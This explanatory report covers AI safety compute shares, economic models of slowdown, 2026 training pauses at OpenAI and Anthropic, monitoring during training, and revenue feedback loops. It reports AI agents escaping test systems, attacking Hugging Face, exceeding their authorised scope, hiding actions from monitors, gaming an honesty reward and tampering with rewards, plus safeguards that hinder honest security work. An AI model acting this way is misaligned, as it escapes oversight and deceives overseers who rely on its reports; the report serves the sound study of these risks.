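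Dean and Larsen propose that companies file a report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor, describing perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects not classed as capability research. They think companies would still find ways to cheat, such as mislabelling capability work or using chips they don't report. They estimate that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors. That should be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, such as the fall from 66% to 20% of compute in their example, but it may be too coarse to tell a safety share of 4% from one of 8%.

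### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The words "to date" fixed the amount, so its share of OpenAI's compute shrank as the total grew, though many readers took the pledge to mean a fifth of the company's compute. If the total doubled every year, chips equal to 20% of the 2023 stock would make up 10% of it after one year, 5% after two and just over 1% after four.

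In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the compute, less than a year after creating it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever and had worked on the original RLHF research, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

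The pledge had no yearly minimum, so the company could delay the spending without visibly breaking the pledge. Later proposals and agreements have not solved this problem. Gan cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's figure, if the two are comparable. The White House accord sets no share for safety research.

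### How much capability research slows down

Gan's model gives a way to turn these shares into time. A company divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i, for inference, the computing that answers their requests). Every chip has one use at a time, so

x + s + i = 1.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of a period of rapid progress to 1 at the end of it, when AI outperforms the best human experts. Its pace is

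dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the company's total compute and φ(F) is how productive research is when models have reached capability F. Better models speed up research, so φ rises as F does. The exponent ε, called an elasticity, determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half. If capability research loses half of its compute, its pace is then multiplied by

(1/2)^(1/2) ≈ 0.71.

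If a company loses half its chips, its capability research slows by about 29%. The slowdown is less than 50% because compute has diminishing returns, and the company can drop its least promising experiments first.

The delay is smaller still if the total stock of chips is growing. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months and the company reaches the endpoint in 18 months at full speed. Halving capability research's share delays the company by about four months, compared with seven and a half months if compute did not grow.

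The same formula estimates how much safety work now takes from capability research, assuming that the compute would otherwise go to that research and that safety work does not improve capability.

| Safety's share of research compute | Slowdown of capability research |
|---|---|
| 6% (Anthropic's estimate) | 3% |
| 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| One-third | 18% |

At 6%, a year of capability research would take about 11 extra days. Even a third would slow it by less than a fifth.

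The elasticity is an assumption, but another model uses a similar one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this formula, halving compute slows progress by about 27%, close to Gan's result. If a company moves 10% of its research labour away from capability research, progress slows by about 5.6%. Moving 10% of its compute slows progress by about 4.6%, and moving 10% of both slows it by 10%, about twice as much as moving either alone.

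Labour in this formula includes work done by AI, so reassigning a tenth of the human researchers may remove much less than a tenth of the labour. Tadepalli also uses the model to question METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. He argues that the company had a strong reason to give its faster researchers more compute, and that AI's own contribution falls below half once this extra compute is counted separately. If he is right, taking compute away from capability research would slow it more than METR's estimate suggests.

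### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A company can free up compute for safety by doing less capability research or by serving its customers less. Gan compares the two sources by how much each one reduces the danger for a given loss of service to customers.

Taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Customers get less service until the endpoint, and safety researchers learn faster.

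Taking compute from capability research supports the same safety work as taking it from customers, and it also delays each new capability, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But the delay also exposes people to the risks of each generation of models for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra time for safety matters more than the longer exposure, so compute taken from research removes about 25% more danger than the same amount taken from customers. Customers are still worse off, because better models reach them later.

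The loss from finishing late depends on how well the research chips can serve customers at the endpoint, when Gan assumes the company no longer needs capability research. If the chips can serve customers straight away, finishing late deprives customers of a large increase in service. The loss is much smaller if the chips are badly suited to that work.

Gan starts from a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A regulator then lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months. If customers alone pay, at a constant rate, their share falls to about 35% and safety's rises to about 15%. The next unit of safety compute reduces danger by these amounts for each unit of service lost:

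| At the endpoint | Customers' share afterwards | If customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freed chips can serve customers | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Freed chips can't serve customers | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from customers costs less than taking it from capability research when customers would get more than 63.5% of the compute at the endpoint. The two cost the same at 63.5%, and taking compute from capability research costs less below that share.

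The threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions. It rises above 100% if the regulator lets customers lose 34.5% of their service value, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left. Taking compute from capability research then does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever happens to the freed chips. The threshold also exceeds 100% if capability research starts with more than about 64% of all compute, since losing one point then slows it less, or if the elasticity is below 0.31. Tadepalli's 0.45 is above that level, so the answer still depends on what customers can use.

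According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. This conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. The share for capability research could be below 64%.

A company might choose differently from Gan's regulator. Anthropic has told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it has available. Gan infers that the company reserves some chips for research when it could have used them to earn revenue, presumably because it values staying ahead of rivals. Such a company would rather take compute for safety from customers than from capability research, because it values the lost sales less than the lost progress. It could then give safety a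 larger share without slowing capability research. Outsiders who want safety work to slow frontier AI development would need to know where the safety compute came from as well as how much there was.

### What the fall from 75% to 51% depends on

Gan also simulates how much extra safety compute would reduce the chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At full speed, the chance is 75%. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, as in the example above, it falls to about 58%. If they give up most of it early, it falls to 51%, still without delaying any capability. Letting the company slow capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point at this level of lost service.

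Devoting compute to safety early works better for two reasons. Safety knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that comes later. The company also has fewer chips and weaker models at the start, so diverting a given share takes less away from customers. In the best allocation Gan found, safety work gets more than a third of all compute at the start and returns to 5% by the halfway point.

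As in Gan's model of competing companies, these percentages follow from assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the same policy reduces it to 14%. Gan also took from that example the judgment that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore can't show that safety research works, because that is one of its assumptions.

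Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

½ + ½√(s/0.05).

Tripling safety's share from 5% to about 15% speeds up learning by about 36%. Whether that saves many lives or hardly any depends on how useful the knowledge is. For a policy that gives safety a constant 14.5%, paid for by customers, Gan varied this usefulness while holding the underlying danger fixed:

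| Assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Danger continues undiminished at the endpoint, except as safety knowledge grows | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Tripling the safety budget lowers risk by 17 percentage points in the main scenario, but by only about one point if safety research is a quarter as productive. The share of its resources that a company spends on safety is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is.

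Moving compute to safety slows capability progress less if safety work also advances capability. In one set of cases, Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capability one-fifth as much as a unit of capability research compute. If the company moves half of its capability research compute to safety, research falls from 50% to 25% of the total and safety rises from 5% to 30%. Capability progress then slows by 22%, compared with 29% without this spillover. If the extra safety compute comes from serving customers instead, capability research keeps all its compute and also benefits from the safety work. At a safety share of 14.5%, capability would advance about 2% faster than if the company had not changed its allocation.

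That small acceleration adds less than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. It also brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for some of the service they gave up. A regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety within the same limit on lost service, and reduce the risk by about five more percentage points. Learning how productive safety research is would reduce the risk very little by comparison, because nearly the same division of compute is best at every level of productivity considered. Within the model, it is therefore more useful to find out which safety projects improve capability than how well safety research works.

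That result depends on a regulator who can see every workload and enforce the shares. Gan models a single company, represents its rivals only by a 12-month limit on delay, and assumes that regulation doesn't change how many chips the company buys. A real company could respond to a required safety share by buying more chips or by labelling capability work as safety. Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so even a cooperative company would have to start keeping new records before a regulator could enforce such a rule.

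## Whether safety findings have delayed or changed AI development

Safety research uses chips and staff, and its findings can also stop a project. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended training or withheld a model more than once, usually after AI agents entered computer systems without permission during tests or training. Most of the suspended work had restarted by December. The stoppages probably delayed the most capable AI systems by weeks rather than months, but some of the resulting changes to training, monitoring and sales may last much longer.

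### What stopped in 2026

In this table, Astra is OpenAI's most powerful line of models. Mythos and Fable are Anthropic's.

| Dates | Finding | What the company held back | What continued | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic worried that Mythos could aid cyberattacks | General release, for about four months | Use by selected partners | OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks |
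| July and August | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | Anthropic said its best models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards |
| August | Anthropic's models had entered real systems during outside tests | Higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks | Other training | OpenAI slowed work on Astra |
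| 7 August to 3 September | Astra might be capable of severe cyberattacks | Parts of its development, and its release, by an unknown amount | Some Astra training under stricter controls | Anthropic disclosed its own partial pause on 31 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Tests of OpenAI's defences | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
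| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Its release, permanently | Sales of earlier models | Anthropic and Google released competing models |
| November to January | No particular incident | Initial training of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks | Sales of existing models | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI described its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It reviewed each project before letting it restart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the large training run had restarted four days earlier but the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

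Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company suspended only the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks a model practises on, such as fixing a faulty program. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still needed a manual check or a better monitor.

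Public statements in mid-August 2026 made OpenAI and Anthropic appear to disagree about pausing more than they did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been pausing part of its training.

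OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September and covered more of its work than the first. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. By then it had barred the models from the internet.

By December, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had made Mythos generally available and released several other models. The initial training of Anthropic's next model was still on hold, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

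News accounts of that last delay differ. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, says that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and that it had continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months. The Associated Press describes only a training delay, which is the better-supported claim.

### Delayed releases and delayed research

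A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales, but its own researchers can keep using the model. In April, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. Most customers could not use the model until June. The decision would have slowed Anthropic's research only if the company had needed the lost income or learned a great deal from customers' use. Anthropic was probably not short of money for training, since its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (The Indian Express, 2026).

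Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also affected customers more directly than research. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, according to a September 2026 Reuters report. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) shows that the upgrade was also cheaper to run, at $4.00 per task on a set of independent tests, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still sold a cheaper model from the same generation as the shelved one, GPT-6.1 Sol.

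OpenAI's two-week pause stopped only part of its research. It covered reinforcement learning, the last major stage of training, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Researchers could also plan experiments and analyse earlier results. A pause in training can still delay every later model that depends on the work. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not said how many days it lost.

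Anthropic's November decision affects an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Pretraining can take months and tens of thousands of chips, so a late start could delay everything built on the new model. Meanwhile, Anthropic is moving technical employees to safety and security projects and setting up computing systems that would make the finished model harder to steal.

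Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research costs it less than 14 days, because it can keep researching with its older models in the meantime. Suppose research goes m times as fast with the new model as with the old one. A wait of w days then delays later research by

w × (1 − 1/m).

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed of research, the delay is seven days. The rule therefore delays research most when AI is speeding it up most, which is when Anthropic most wants to slow it down. But the delay can't exceed 14 days per model, and a company expecting very rapid self-improvement might need much longer to examine each one.

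### Safety and other motives

AI companies also delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Anthropic did not release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024 as planned. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not cite safety as a reason. A smaller, cheaper Anthropic model already matched the previous Opus, and other developers were also reportedly facing delays and disappointing results. A delay is therefore poor evidence of caution unless something connects it to a safety finding.

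A safety warning briefly delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei postponed the release, even though rivals were preparing their own launches and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The company had little to gain commercially from waiting, although the delay was short.

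OpenAI slowed Astra in August under a rule it had written in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, links the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models are. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right protections. Because the rule was adopted years earlier, it is better evidence of OpenAI's motive than an explanation given afterwards would be. However, OpenAI still decided for itself when Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks and when the safeguards were good enough.

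Anthropic's motive for its latest delay is less certain. In the prospectus it published on 26 October, the company disclosed that it had put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. A month later, Amodei announced a six-week delay and said that no specific incident had caused it. These may be the same delay. If so, Anthropic first described it to investors as a security measure and later to the public as an example of slowing down for safety.

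Preventing theft serves public safety, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but it also protects the company's lead over its rivals. A developer with no interest in public safety would still put some of this protection in place, so only part of the six weeks may be a sacrifice for public safety.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at explaining to users what it had done. An agent that exceeds its instructions can be dangerous, but it is also a bad product, so customers might have forced OpenAI to fix both faults even if nobody outside the company was at risk.

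Publicity is another possible motive, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power. Fortune (2026) notes that both companies disclosed their summer pauses while they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because the shares had been volatile since their debut and a recovery in other technology stocks could have lifted them. But it suggests that the announcement did not cost shareholders much, at least that day.

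Critics quoted in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argue that the potential profits from faster progress will always outweigh talk of slowing down. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. With so much money at stake, short pauses are to be expected, and most of these were short, but the critics' argument doesn't show that the pauses were insincere.

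A company's motive for pausing matters most for predicting what it will do next. If it has paused only when security or product quality also required it, its record is weak evidence of whether it would pause for safety alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best evidence here that a company would do so, but that test lasted only a week.

### What the capability trend can show

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was slightly above its earlier trend just after OpenAI's first pause. If the pauses had slowed AI substantially, the best score might have fallen below that trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates as the trend since September 2024.

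Another index, from Artificial Analysis, gives some indication of progress in models released after OpenAI's second pause. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 57 on the same version of the index. The score of OpenAI's best public model therefore rose by about five points in 75 days, despite an 11-day pause and an abandoned release. Epoch's index uses a different scale, so these scores can't be added to its trend line.

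Neither index shows an obvious slowdown, but a delay of a few weeks would be very hard to see. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress would lower Epoch's score by about 0.5 points, and six weeks by about 1.6. Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points for OpenAI's older o1 model, so a revision to the index could hide most of a two-week delay.

Faster progress could also hide a delay. Suppose the underlying rate rises from 14 to 15.8 points a year, but the leading company loses six weeks. After a year, its score has risen by

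15.8 × (46/52) ≈ 14 points.

This result is the same as steady progress with no pause. The assumption is plausible, given METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Companies paused partly because their models' capabilities were growing so fast, so pauses are likely to coincide with periods when the trend would otherwise have risen.

The available scores also come too early to fully measure the effects of these delays. OpenAI paused only some of Astra's training and held back larger runs meant for its later versions, so GPT-6 Astra's September score doesn't reflect most of any effect. The effect of Anthropic's current delay won't appear in public scores until the company releases the model it now plans to start training in January.

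The top score can also come from a company that did not pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped its frontier training in September, so the industry's trend in top scores could look normal even if OpenAI had fallen behind its own schedule.

A dip in the trend wouldn't prove that safety work caused it either. The delay to Opus 3.5, for example, is unexplained. A better test would compare a company's dated internal plans with what it trained and when. Embedded evaluators might be able to see such plans, though companies would probably resist publishing them.

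### One estimate of the delay

Anthropic's postponed training run is the easiest case to estimate because its starting point and length are the best defined. If Anthropic's nearest rival doesn't change its pace, the postponement delays frontier capability by as long as it delays Anthropic's model, up to the lead that model would otherwise have had over the rival.

Fable 5.2 scored three points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. At OpenAI's recent rate of about five points in 75 days, the company would close that gap in about six weeks. This estimate is unreliable because the rate depends on when OpenAI chose to release its models, and a point may be harder to gain near the top of the index than lower down.

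Anthropic's lead also depends on the task, and the company may have no lead on long professional tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of such tasks, at about 5% of the cost.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement of initial training | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Time that Anthropic makes up later | 3 weeks | None |
| Delay to Anthropic's model (d) | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
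| Lead over nearest rival (L) | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Delay to frontier capability | 1 week | 6 weeks |

In the low case, Anthropic makes up half of the lost time because its researchers use the wait to prepare better data and training methods. The frontier slips by only one week because a rival reaches the same capability by then. In the high case, Anthropic recovers none of the lost time, and its rival is far enough behind that the frontier slips by the full six weeks. A one-week delay corresponds to about 0.3 points on Epoch's index, and a six-week delay to about 1.6.

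The true figure could be zero if another company is already ahead, or more than six weeks if Anthropic extends the delay and has a longer lead. The lower half of the range seems more likely, given how often the companies overtook one another in the autumn.

When one company pauses, a rival might use the opportunity to win customers and invest the proceeds in a larger model, or it might feel less pressure and spend more time on its own tests. There is little evidence for either response because the companies' summer pauses, which followed incidents, happened at almost the same time.

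Anthropic made a similar argument against stopping alone in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it said that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without giving society the time it needs to deliberate. A credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Five months later, Anthropic delayed its own training run without such an agreement. The estimate supports its June argument about speed, since a single company can't delay the frontier by more than its lead. But the company can use all six weeks to make its own model safer.

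### Restricted access

Safety findings have changed who can use some AI capabilities. OpenAI decided to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to more people doing defensive work. Other customers get a version that refuses many requests for advanced cybersecurity help. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks aimed at getting this help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and skilled attackers may find methods it didn't try.

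These restrictions also inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt honest work, including tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the newer model has stricter safeguards that could hinder some people who look for security flaws to fix them.

Restricted access can give defenders a head start, but it doesn't change when a capability first exists. It protects the public less well from a model that misbehaves inside the company or is stolen. Restricted access also didn't stop OpenAI from selling more capable systems. GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded by expanding its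 monitoring and tightening its filters.

### Monitoring during training

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text.
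2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern.
4. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models being monitored. This could eventually delay research more than the summer pause did. If two-fifths of a company's research computing needs such monitoring and its total stock of chips is fixed, the company would need 8% more computing to do the same research. Under Gan's assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing, a year of progress would take about two extra weeks. That is as long as OpenAI's pause,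 but the delay would recur every year. The true share of research that needs monitoring is unknown.

Anthropic built a detector that blocks an AI agent's action if the agent appears to be trying to escape from a test, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company modified the version used in training because a model that lost points whenever a monitor caught it could learn to hide its behaviour instead of stopping it.

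Testing has already improved these defences. During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

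### Evidence before training

Developers have also changed what models learn. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, corrected the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. In April, it stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken instructions or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

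As part of the same security effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers from new products to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict standards before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. Some researchers also moved from training models to working on safeguards. The company later acknowledged that it had overlooked tests run by outside partners in this effort. The incidents it disclosed in July took place during those tests.

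An experiment by Anthropic suggests that correcting the training tasks was worthwhile. Its researchers gave a model further training on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, it then tried to escape from its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the researchers compared the same model before and after the flawed training, this is better evidence that the tasks changed its behavior than a comparison of two different products would be. But ordinary training doesn't concentrate known bad tasks in this way, so the result can't show how much harm the spring clean-up prevented.

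The companies have also begun to require more evidence of safety before large training runs. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have mostly made safety cases for finished models. In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. Anthropic now requires staff to recertify repaired tasks before reusing them in training.

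These requirements come close to a safety case for training, but each company still decides how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's August announcement included no measurable standard for its large run. Amodei has proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless their safety had improved to match. An outside body could then refuse permission more independently than a company reviewing its own models.

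It is also unclear how well evidence about one model predicts the behaviour of the next. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very hard cybersecurity tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved the next version because it did not stay within its authorised tasks reliably enough.

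## When the cycle between safety and growth sustains itself

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up sales that could have helped pay for later models and more safety work. Safety work that helps sell a model brings in more money for both. Because revenue funds research that leads to more sales, a small gain or loss in revenue can grow over time. How much it grows depends on the share of each new dollar the company reinvests and how much revenue that investment brings in.

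### An illustrative cycle

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI company earns an extra dollar, spends a share s of it on safety work and a share k on capability research. Each dollar of safety work later brings in a dollars of new revenue, and each dollar of capability research brings in c dollars. In the next round, the original dollar therefore produces

G = sa + kc

dollars. This is the loop gain. The company reinvests the new revenue in the same way and gets G² dollars in the following round, then G³, and so on. If G is below one, the total, including the original dollar, approaches

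1 + G + G² + … = 1 / (1 − G).

Suppose the company spends 6 cents of each extra dollar on safety and 50 cents on capability, with c = 1.5. The result then depends on how much revenue the safety work brings in:

| Revenue from $1 of safety work (a) | Loop gain | Total revenue | Total spent on safety | Total spent on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.93 | $14.29 | $0.86 | $7.14 |
| Nothing | 0.75 | $4.00 | $0.24 | $2.00 |
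| −$2 | 0.63 | $2.70 | $0.16 | $1.35 |

When a is 3, customers want the safety work, as they did with RLHF. The work takes only 6 cents of each dollar but more than triples total revenue, because it raises a gain that was already fairly close to one. When a is zero, nobody pays for the work, and revenue grows as much as it would if the company did no safety work and kept the money. When a is −2, each dollar of safety work loses two dollars of sales, for example because a safeguard turns customers away. The original dollar still more than doubles, because capability research brings in enough to make up for the loss.

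None of these cycles sustains itself, because each round is smaller than the one before. The gain would exceed one only if a were above about 4.2, or if c were above about 1.64 with a still at 3. Growth would then continue without a further push as long as the returns held up.

When the gain is close to one, small differences in it have a large effect on the total. The original dollar grows to about $8 if a is 2 and to $100 if a is 4. Even a fairly good estimate of a might therefore not show whether a company is close to a self-sustaining cycle. The growth can also be slow. With a gain of 0.93, it takes about ten rounds to reach half of the final total. If a round lasts six months, that takes five years, and the market will have changed by then.

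In every row, the company spends about eight times as much on capability as on safety. Safety work that sells well therefore increases both budgets in the same proportion. Whether the world becomes safer depends on how much protection and how much dangerous capability each dollar buys.

A rule that moves money from capability to safety could speed up the cycle. If the company moved 10 cents of each dollar and a stayed at 3, its gain would rise from 0.93 to 1.08. If a were 1, the gain would fall from 0.81 to 0.76. The rule slows revenue growth only if safety work brings in less than capability research does. In practice, a would probably fall as the company used up the safety projects that customers want.

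### What the example leaves out

The 6% matches Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of its research compute in one week, which is not the same as safety's share of an extra dollar of revenue. The 50% resembles the share of compute assumed for capability research in Gan's allocation model. The returns are harder to measure. A company could measure *a* only if it knew how much it would have sold with an equally capable but less safe model. As Tsoy's model implies, *a* is also smaller than the full value of safety work, because customers keep part of the benefit.

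Outside money can keep the cycle going when revenue alone would not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. If each extra dollar of revenue attracted 8 cents of new investment, and the company spent it in the same proportions as revenue, a gain of 0.93 would rise to just over one. This works only while investors expect returns to continue, because they eventually want their money back. The example also leaves out donors who own AI shares, who add to safety budgets separately.

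Returns eventually fall because a company first sells to the customers who need AI most, and later customers are harder to win. If the gain starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 each round, the cycle sustains itself at first. The extra revenue per round rises from $1.00 to $1.59 over four rounds, then stops growing and begins to shrink.

Research runs into similar limits. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples, which reflects a common view that agents are finding the easy improvements first. In a contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, 82 steps had made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder, which also reports METR's estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1%. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.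 AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest so far.

Some limits come from outside the industry, such as local opposition to the data centres that companies need to turn revenue into capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that this opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether capability growth already sustains itself

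Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, is a second feedback loop, and it does not depend on customers. Cunningham and eight other economists examined whether this loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the computing used for training stopped growing.

An AI system can do a great deal of research without reaching that point. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, progress may slow down even when AI does all the work. The acceleration sustains itself only if

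(return to research) × (research gain per point of capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

Each factor has its own estimate:

- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The economists assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1.
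- The research gain is the proportional increase in research effort when the best model scores one point higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
- The response of capability is about 6.5, which means that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

The condition then holds if one extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

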